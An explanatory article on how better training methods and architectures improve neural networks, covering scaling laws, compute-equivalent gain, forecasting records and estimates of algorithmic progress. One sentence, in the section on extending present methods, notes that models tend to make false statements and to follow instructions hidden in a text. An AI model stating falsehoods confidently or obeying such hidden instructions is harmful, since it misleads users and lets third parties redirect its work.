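# Better training methods and architectures for neural networks: expected gains and the record of forecasts

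## What counts as a better method, and how gains are measured

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks now write prose and software, recognise images and predict the shapes of proteins. They have improved because developers use far more computing power on them than they did ten years ago, and because researchers have found ways to build and train them that get better results from the same amount of computing power. People disagree about how much more improvement better methods can bring. Many researchers have forecast specific gains by specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

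### Networks, training and attention

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and sends a result to the next layer. The weights are also called parameters, and the largest language models have more than a trillion of them. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, which units connect to which, and what calculation each layer performs. People design the architecture, and training sets the weights.

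A language model is a network that predicts text. A program first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent for the right token. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing each of the network's weights would raise or lower the loss. The optimizer, the rule for changing the weights, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

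The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, C, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each token requires about six operations per weight. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for passing the token through the network, and about four are for computing the corrections to the weights. A model with N weights trained on D tokens therefore needs roughly C = 6ND operations.

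Nearly all leading language models share one architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) singles out its attention mechanism, which determines the parts of the input that matter most for interpreting a given word. At each position in a text, the network computes a score for every position it may draw on, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the information from those positions according to their shares. In the sentence "The glass fell off the table and it broke", a trained network can give "glass" a large share at the position of "it". The LSTM (long short-term memory), which led language modelling before the transformer, works through a text one token at a time and carries information forward in a summary of fixed size. A transformer can process all positions of a training text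 at once, which suits chips built for parallel work, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

### Where a method can improve

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training, usually the longest stage, teaches the model to predict text from a very large collection and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training is all the training that follows, including training on examples of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards may come from human ratings or, for problems with definite answers, as in mathematics and code, from automatic checks.

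Researchers can improve the architecture, the optimizer, the data or post-training. They can replace the whole architecture, as when the transformer replaced the LSTM, or change its details. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) include among changes of method the activation function, the way the network encodes word order, and the schedule by which the optimizer's steps shrink during training. A better optimizer lowers the loss in fewer steps. Researchers can improve the data by filtering it more strictly, removing duplicates, or using text that another model has written for the purpose. Post-training methods can improve while pre-training stays the same.

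Finally, gains can come from using more computation when a model answers a question. The model can write out intermediate steps before answering, or produce many candidate answers from which a second program picks one. This raises scores on hard problems but requires extra computation for every question, which a measure of training compute alone leaves out. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such techniques along with other additions to finished models. They found that some added nothing to the computation needed per answer, while others multiplied it by a hundred.

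### The scaling law

Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow, and the regularity gives researchers something to measure methods against. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

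L is the loss after pre-training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, a and b are fitted constants; a and b set how fast the two terms shrink as N and D grow.

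In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 usable data points from a published graph and found that the original Chinchilla constants fitted them badly. The fitting routine had stopped too early, and the published exponents were given to too few decimal places. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

The formula can be used to compare two models from the original study that had about the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the removable part of Gopher's loss is 0.18, with 0.05 due to its size and 0.13 to its data. For Chinchilla it is 0.16, with 0.08 due to each. These figures are extrapolations, since both models are larger than any in the fit. Despite this small difference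 in loss, Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. The gain came from dividing the compute differently between parameters and data. Earlier advice was to use ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each.

Small errors in the constants matter a good deal for such advice. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio its developers used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a ratio of 20 minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but that developers often train a small model on far more data because it will take less compute to run afterwards. Such a model looks wasteful if one counts only training compute.

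The formula also fits completed runs better than it predicts larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original data well overall, but that when its constants are fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in compute widens. Anyone who uses a scaling law to estimate how much compute an old method would have needed at today's scale takes on that error too.

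### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Test scores are a poor measure of methods. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observe that a five-point rise in accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent is much more impressive than one from 89 to 94, and that different tests use different units. They propose holding performance constant and measuring how much training compute it takes to reach that level.

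Suppose an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new method needs 2.5 × 10^23. The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's, which is 4. If a developer adopts the new method and still uses 10^24 FLOP, its effective compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to match the result. In general, effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over some reference method.

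The step from the first half of the example to the other hides an assumption. The gain of 4 came from a comparison at the loss that the old method reaches with 10^24 FLOP, and the developer who keeps spending 10^24 ends up at a lower loss, where nobody has measured the gain. Davidson and colleagues define the gain at that better level of performance:

1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and record its performance.
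2. Train a model with the same C by the new method and record its performance, which is higher.
3. Estimate C′, the compute with which the old method would have matched the higher figure.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Both routes give 4 only if the gain is the same at both scales. Some improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute rather than a single number.

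Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, build the idea into the scaling law by replacing N and D with an effective number of parameters and an effective amount of data, both of which grow each year as methods improve. Because compute is proportional to N times D, a method that doubles both effective quantities brings a gain of 4. Their main model assumes that progress multiplies the inputs and leaves the exponents a and b unchanged. Variants with changing exponents fitted almost as well, so the record of past models is not enough to tell which description is right. Ho and colleagues also leave out post-training.

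A single gain can mislead for more ordinary reasons. One is that it applies to only one test. Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, matched models with more than 20 times its training compute on some questions of fact and arithmetic. It gained nothing in translation, although one of its tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues, who calculated these figures, add that a very high gain may only mean that extra compute barely improves the old method on that test. The gain also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) argues that a low target tends to understate progress. Finally, researchers tend to publish the comparisons that favor their own method.

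### Old capabilities for less, and new ones

A more efficient method can make a given performance affordable to more developers, or let a developer get more performance from a given budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to measure each directly. For the access effect, it looks for models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute, and for the performance effect, it tracks how capability rises among models with similar training compute.

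A better method can reach an existing capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. On a simple graph of performance against compute, these two effects are the same shift of one curve, but in practice a method can produce the first without the second. The clearest case is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can reproduce an existing capability with a fraction of the training compute, especially if the compute used to train the larger model is not counted. But according to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, a developer cannot surpass existing capabilities by using another 10^25 FLOP on distillation. The developer would have no better model to learn from.

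It is therefore debatable whether efficiency figures overstate or understate progress at the frontier. Hernandez and Brown think they understate it, because their measurement starts when a system first reaches a level of performance and so omits whatever made that level reachable. For example, they suggest that DQN, an early game-playing network, might have needed at least a thousand times more compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the first program to reach that level. No one ran that experiment, and they concede that such hypothetical comparisons can produce astronomical numbers without much meaning. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, allows for the opposite bias, because methods may reduce the compute needed for known capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. Effective compute combines both effects in one measure. A measured fall in the compute needed to match last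 year's performance is thus weak evidence, taken alone, about when an entirely new capability will arrive.

Some improvements cannot be given an efficiency figure. A model that can only output text cannot open a web page or run a program. If a developer connects it to a browser and it completes a task that requires one, there is no C′ to estimate, because no amount of compute would have let the unconnected model complete it. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many such systems and suggest comparing two tool-using systems with each other instead. Toolformer could have a figure because a model without tools can at least attempt an arithmetic question. There is also no C′ for answering questions about a photograph if the original network has no image input, because it cannot receive the photograph.

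### How to score a forecast

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as the best score any model will reach by a certain date on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule). A careful forecaster gives a range of possible values. Suppose her median is a score of 40 per cent and her 80 per cent interval runs from 25 to 60. She thinks the score is equally likely to fall above or below 40, with a one in ten chance that it falls below 25 and a one in ten chance that it exceeds 60. A result of 65 would lie above the 90th percentile of her forecast.

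A single result above the 90th percentile of a forecast is weak evidence of a bad forecast, since one in ten should land there anyway. If half of a long list of results land above it, the forecasts were too low and also too confident. The list needs to be varied, because ten benchmarks that all jumped after one new training technique are closer to one surprise than to ten. When the forecast is of a date, an event that comes sooner than expected falls at a low percentile instead.

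Other questions have a yes or no answer, and for these the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a forecast of 80 per cent:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better by giving that answer every time. Some tournaments add up the squared differences for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so readers need to check which version each tournament used before comparing results. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, and a poor score on hard questions may reflect more skill than a good score on easy ones.

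### Terms

Writers in this field use several neighbouring words loosely. The stricter meanings are these.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | The fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, owed to methods and architectures |
| Software progress | The same fall when better data counts along with better methods |
| Scale-dependent improvement | An improvement whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute |
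| Reasoning training | Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which teaches a model to work at length before it answers |
| Continual learning | The ability to go on acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after deployment |
| Superforecaster | A person whom tournament organisers selected for an accurate forecasting record |

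## Arguments that large improvements remain, and arguments that they do not

Nobody can measure the gain from a method that does not exist yet, so people who expect large gains rely on indirect arguments. The most common is a comparison between language models and children.

### Children, words and evolution

People learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. The brain is a physical system, so other hardware could presumably learn the same way. If so, methods much more data-efficient than today's are possible, and researchers could find one.

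Estimates of the gap between how many words a child meets and how many a language model trains on are reasonably firm. BabyLM is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might meet. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts a child's exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 10^7 to 10^8 words for a young child and says modern models often train on 10^12 to 10^13, a ratio between ten thousand and a million. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel puts the ratio close to a million, comparing about 200 million tokens by adulthood with tens to hundreds of trillions for a frontier model. Only the top of that range gives a million, and at ten trillion tokens the ratio is 50,000.

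Language models do badly when trained on child-sized amounts of data. Feng and colleagues trained small models on the speech that 20 families recorded around their young children. With one family's recordings, about 142,000 tokens on average, a model with 124 million parameters picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 55 per cent of the time (chance is 50). With all 2.8 million tokens it reached 67 per cent, but on tests of everyday knowledge of the world it stayed at 50 per cent. This is limited evidence that models learn less efficiently than children, because 2.8 million tokens is only about what a child at the low end of the BabyLM range hears in a year, and the transcripts leave out everything the child saw.

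Entrants in the BabyLM challenge may train on up to 100 million words, but *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that the best entries had not learned to produce and understand basic questions, which children manage by the age of two. The rules capped the amount of text but not the number of passes over it, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores rose strongly with training compute. Extra computation can apparently make up for some of the missing data, so a method could be more data-efficient without saving any compute.

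The usual reply to this comparison is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms, and that animals learn fast because they start life with highly structured brains. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives the example of a zebra that runs within minutes of birth, according to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025). The genome is much too small to list each of the brain's connections, so it must hold compressed rules for wiring them. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to work out how such rules could produce a circuit that needs little further learning.

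The genome's small size also limits how much of human learning evolution can explain. The genome holds about 700 megabytes, according to Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency*, while frontier models take up terabytes. Genes do not vary with the language a person speaks, so they cannot store any particular language's vocabulary. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, accepts in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that evolution may explain human vision and movement. He thinks it cannot explain how well people learn mathematics and programming, which hardly existed until recently.

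Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and objectives for learning, but that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. If he is right, the reply about evolution leaves most of the case for large improvements intact, because those settings and objectives would be a compact recipe for learning, which is what researchers want. The time evolution took is still a reason to be less hopeful about finding one soon.

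*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most of the gap comes from several causes, whose importance varies between comparisons. They include what evolution built in, the small size of today's models relative to their training data, and the brain's apparent use of an internal model of the world to learn from imagined experience. The usual comparisons also set people with years of experience against a network that starts from random weights. The essay illustrates the effect of earlier experience with a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues. Participants normally finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took over 20 when the experimenters masked the main visual cues to what the objects were. Children also see and touch the things that words describe, which a text-only model never does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like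 AI, objects in a comment on the essay that deafblind people are about as competent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing senses.

Brain size could explain part of the remaining gap, since larger models learn more from each token. Patel compares 100 trillion synapses in a brain with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. But in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, adding parameters without limit to a compute-optimal model removes only the part of the loss that depends on model size. Patel calculates that this would cut the data needed for a given loss by a factor of about ten, or about seven with the corrected constants. If the formula holds so far outside the range of models used to fit it, most of a ten-thousandfold gap would remain. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* speculates that a different regime, with extremely large models, very high learning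 rates and small, diverse datasets, would get around this limit.

The two sides also disagree about how much compute better methods would need. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most ways of closing the gap would need more total compute than frontier systems use now. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to run human-level AI, and even to train it from scratch. This disagreement matters more for compute-equivalent gain than the gap in the number of words that humans and models learn from.

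The brain's energy use is even harder to interpret. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the largest supercomputer draws. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* puts it at 12 watts, against 21 megawatts for the supercomputer Frontier. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years, as much as Frontier uses in nine minutes. However, power use depends on the hardware as well as the method of learning, and a new training method does not change how much energy a chip uses for each operation. Nobody has a good way to express the brain's work in FLOP either. Sutskever allows that neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case a better training method could save less compute.

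### Constants and exponents

A mathematical argument concerns the shape of the scaling law. Excess loss, the part of the loss that can be removed, falls roughly as a power of compute, C. If it falls as C^-a, halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute, which is about 100 times for a = 0.15 and 32 times for a = 0.20. The corrected Chinchilla constants imply that a is about 0.18 when developers divide compute well between parameters and data, so halving the excess loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

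An improvement that changes only the constant in front of the power is worth the same at every scale. With an exponent of 0.15, cutting the excess loss by 10 per cent gives a compute-equivalent gain of (1/0.9)^(1/0.15), which is about 2. Suppose instead that a new method has an exponent of 0.20 and ties with the old one at some amount of compute C₀. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs an amount C′ such that

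(C′/C₀)^0.15 = (C/C₀)^0.20

which gives a gain of C′/C = (C/C₀)^(1/3). This gain grows without limit as training runs get larger.

| Compute, relative to the tie at C₀ | Gain from a 10% lower constant | Gain from the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100 |

The arithmetic is sound, but it is much less clear that new methods change exponents. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which relies on the retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, identifies only two changes that became more valuable with scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. The exponent may also depend mainly on the statistics of the text, in which case no architecture would change it much.

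Even if a method with a better exponent exists, researchers could easily miss it. At a thousandth of C₀, it needs ten times as much compute as the old method, so a laboratory that screens ideas in small runs would discard it.

### Missing abilities

Data efficiency and exponents are matters of degree, but current models seem to lack some human abilities altogether, which gives researchers something definite to look for. They mention continual learning most often. Models stop learning when training ends, but people learn on the job, so continual learning must be possible and at least one large improvement remains to be made.

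Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation to develop a new model architecture. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart), describes their reasoning. A model can already use new information that a user puts in its context, the text it is currently processing, but the context has limited room and its contents disappear when the session ends. Developers can instead fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights with new data, but this takes a lot of data and computation and can wipe out earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants an architecture that itself specifies how the model learns from experience.

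Sutskever describes a similar target, a system like a very able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

The argument does show that something is missing, but not when it will be found or, as with image input, what compute-equivalent gain it would bring. The lack may also matter less in practice than it seems. Developers can collect a model's failures and retrain it, and Patel points out that they can spread the cost over billions of sessions, which makes even very inefficient training worthwhile. Tworek has also been confident before that he knew the missing piece, which he then thought was large-scale reinforcement learning. In 2024 he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, might arrive in 2025.

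### Harder ideas and ceilings

The case against large gains draws on the history of other fields, where researchers tended to find the easy ideas first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind staff, says that AI research probably follows the same pattern.

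Moore's law continued for decades even as progress became harder, because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Growing difficulty slows a field only when research effort stops growing fast enough to compensate. Genewein and colleagues say the big unknown is how much AI systems will contribute to research. Such systems could add a great deal of effort quickly, but they would still have to wait for the results of large experiments.

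Byrnes objects to exponential forecasts because much of what developers count as progress cannot keep compounding. He calls this part optimization, which means fitting a training run to particular chips by using more compact number formats or faster ways of doing the same calculation. FlashAttention, a more efficient way to compute attention, apparently made some training setups three times as fast. A developer might gain a factor of 20 from optimization over a careless first version. The gains are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100 per cent of the time and no number can take up less than one bit. Some of the work only keeps utilisation from falling as clusters of chips grow. Counting that work as an improvement in methods, when the extra chips are already counted as added compute, counts the same gain twice.

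Byrnes's worked example is nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a small language model. For about $73, it trains a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this drop might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from improvements to the core learning method and 2.5 from optimizations, though he did not check the split in detail. If the split is right, treating the whole drop as algorithmic progress would overstate the core method's contribution more than a hundredfold.

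### Two schools

Another reason Byrnes separates these factors is to get evidence on an old dispute about how fast AI could improve if something replaced language models.

One school of thought, loosely associated with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people who work on a machine-learning problem very soon come close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. After that, large gains come only from doing something different. The opposing school holds that many improvements remain for any such problem, and that they take many thousands of person-years to find and together yield gains of orders of magnitude.

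The history of language models favours Christiano's side if Byrnes's estimates are right. He estimates that the core learning method has improved by probably less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, excluding the transformer itself and its proper settings. His confidence is low. He has never trained a language model, and he regards the history of language models as weak evidence about a future paradigm. His original estimate was a factor of three to five, which he raised to ten after readers' comments in February 2026.

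The Chinchilla correction does not fit the pattern well, because developers had divided their compute badly between parameters and data for about two years. Byrnes replies that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it required paying for many large runs first.

Byrnes thinks improvements to a method run out quickly, but he is not pessimistic about their total size. He expects a new paradigm that needs very little compute, and he expects researchers to use up its easy gains fast, so that capabilities would jump. Someone who believes many improvements remain would expect long, steady progress. A slow decade for core methods would therefore be evidence against steady progress, but would leave the jump as likely as before. The record of language models also cannot test a forecast about whatever replaces them.

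### Replacing present methods or extending them

Critics who want new methods object to different parts of the current ones. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that systems should learn to predict the world in an abstract form and use those predictions to plan. Language models instead predict the next word. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that language models imitate people and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions.

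Sutton's objection carries some weight because he also wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which many people cite in favour of scaling. The essay argues that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Language models use vast computation, but they also depend on human writing. Karpathy concedes that they lack a single, clean learning algorithm that could simply be left to learn from the world. Genewein and colleagues also have reservations about the essay's lesson, because brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem and breakthroughs have come from searching more cleverly.

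Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In November 2025 he said the field was back in an age of research, with bigger computers. He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but is likely to have a worse career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100.

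Sutskever also argues that new ideas do not necessarily require the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current wave of deep learning in 2012, used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel answered that the transformer became standard only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. The exponent arithmetic supports Patel's point, since a small test can overstate or understate how much a method will help at large scale.

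Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer and now chief technology officer of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, also doubts that scaling it will be enough. In September, Sakana AI (2026) announced that a research group that had been growing inside the company was looking for alternatives. The company notes that the brain learns continuously and needs little data, and says it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs were left. It also admits that the first version of a new approach may well perform worse than the one it is meant to replace. Sakana AI, Core Automation and Safe Superintelligence all have a commercial interest in the claim that present methods fall short, and Google DeepMind has one in the methods it already uses.

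Genewein and colleagues present the case for extending the current approach but do not commit to it. They see a fairly broad consensus that pre-training followed by today's later training stages, with the weights fixed at the end, will not reach human-level AI. But they think the missing pieces, such as better working memory, continual learning and training in interactive environments, might be added to the current approach. They cannot rule out that some faults, such as a tendency to make false statements or to follow instructions hidden in a text, will require a bigger change.

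Part of the disagreement is over labels. Genewein and colleagues would call a transformer that kept learning after deployment an evolution of the current paradigm, while Tworek and Anil would call it a next-generation architecture. Tworek and Anil do not insist that such an architecture abandon the transformer.

### Predictions of a wall

Few of these arguments include dates, but Marcus made a testable claim in his March 2022 *Nautilus* essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He suggested that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns, and pointed to signs that larger models were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation.

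As a forecast of a nearby limit, this was wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year later and did much better on tests of reasoning. By the autumn of 2026, Genewein and colleagues could list AI results that included a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Several of these results come from the developers' own reports, and some of the mathematics has not yet been independently checked. Even with a generous allowance for exaggeration and error, these results far exceed anything from 2022.

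Marcus's complaint about truthfulness has held up better than his forecast. Sakana AI still names confident false statements as a basic unsolved problem, though Genewein and colleagues say newer models have improved on it to some degree. His preference for hybrids has also held up better. Many of the recent machine-written proofs are in Lean, a language in which a symbolic program checks every step by explicit rules, but a neural network finds the proof.

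A narrower dispute began in November 2024, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded publicly that "there is no wall."

Developers then put much more effort into reasoning training, and by 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after initial pre-training had begun to match and overtake it in compute. The doubters were thus largely right that pre-training alone would not sustain progress, though Sutskever himself mentioned a year later that Google seemed to have got more out of pre-training with Gemini. Models were still improving in 2026, so anyone who had concluded that they would soon stop was wrong. A forecast about one training stage was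 a poor guide to overall progress because developers could move their effort to another stage.

### What a 2015 review expected

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award, published *Deep learning*, a review of their field, in *Nature* in 2015. They expected the approach to have many more successes soon because it needed little engineering by hand and could easily use more computation and data. They thought new architectures and learning algorithms would speed up this progress.

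In their 2015 review "Deep learning", Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton expected unsupervised learning, which doesn't use human labels, to become far more important in the longer term. At the time, most successful systems learned from examples that people had labelled. Pre-training on raw text, which needs no labels, has since proved them right.

The review predicted that recurrent networks would get much better at language once they learned to attend selectively to one part of a text at a time. Attention did become central, but two years later the transformer used it without recurrence, and recurrent networks soon lost their lead.

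Their forecast for vision was less accurate. They expected much of the progress to come from systems that combine convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, with recurrent networks that learn by reinforcement where to look. Most of the advance in the following years came instead from deeper convolutional networks and then from transformers that process the whole image. They described the combination of reinforcement learning and deep networks as still in its infancy, and it later became very important, first in games and then in training language models to reason.

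Finally, they expected major progress in AI from systems that combine learned representations with complex reasoning, and called for new paradigms that would replace the rule-based handling of symbols with operations on large vectors. Language models now reason at length, and every step of the calculation is an operation on vectors. But the models still do much of that reasoning in symbols, by writing words and formulas one token at a time and reading them back.

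## Estimates from the record of published models

Developers have released hundreds of models with publication dates and test scores, and outsiders can estimate the training compute of many of them. Several groups have used these data to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen. Their central estimates range from less than a factor of 2 per year to about a factor of 60.

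Many of them report a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by half. If that takes h months, the requirement falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year. Differences of a few months add up quickly:

| Halving time | Factor per year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 | 13 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 180 |
| 3 months | 16 | 1 million |
| 2 months | 64 | 1 billion |

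### Following the least compute over time

The simpler of the two main approaches has four steps:

1. Choose a level of capability, such as a score on a benchmark.
2. List the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Keep the first model, and after it only those that needed less compute than every model before them.
4. Plot the compute of these record-holders against their dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. The slope is the rate of progress.

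Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the test images. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks from public code and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, from 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

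The gain came from making fewer passes through the training images and using fewer operations per pass. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations in each. ShuffleNet, an earlier record-holder, had a 21-fold gain, with 3.8 times fewer passes and 5.5 times fewer operations in each.

Hernandez and Brown give no interval for the factor of 44, but their own checks show that it depends on how long AlexNet trained and on the learning schedule of the later networks. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30. The learning schedule had a larger effect. The usual schedule cuts the size of the training steps tenfold after 30 passes, and many of the later networks reached the target at the 31st pass. When Hernandez and Brown made the steps shrink smoothly instead, the measured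 gain often rose by a factor of 2 to 4, while the networks' final accuracy hardly changed.

They found a similar rate for a higher accuracy target on ImageNet, and faster rates in the board game Go, the video game Dota and machine translation. In translation, a transformer from 2017 matched a 2014 system with 1/61 of the compute, a reduction of about a factor of 4 a year.

Aaron Scher applied the same approach to recent language models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. He fitted a separate line for each of several capability levels, using models released from 2023 to 2025. On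 the median line, the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted mean, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives about 60. Taking earlier research into account as well, he expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Each of these lines rests on only a few models, which can produce extreme estimates. Anson Ho, the first author of two of the other studies in this section, gives examples in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI. One of Scher's capability levels yields a factor of 30,000 a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the factor would be 5^12, or 244 million. It is much more likely that the two developers differed in efficiency than that the whole field improved fivefold in a month.

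The choice of target also changes the result. Ho and colleagues tried the approach on language models and got a halving time of 15 months when the target was the performance of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, but 6 months for GPT-2's and 7 for Gopher's. They decided not to rely on the approach.

### Fitting an equation

The other approach uses every model with adequate data, including those that set no record. The researcher fits an equation in which performance depends on compute and date, then uses it to estimate how much extra compute would have raised performance as much as a year of better methods did.

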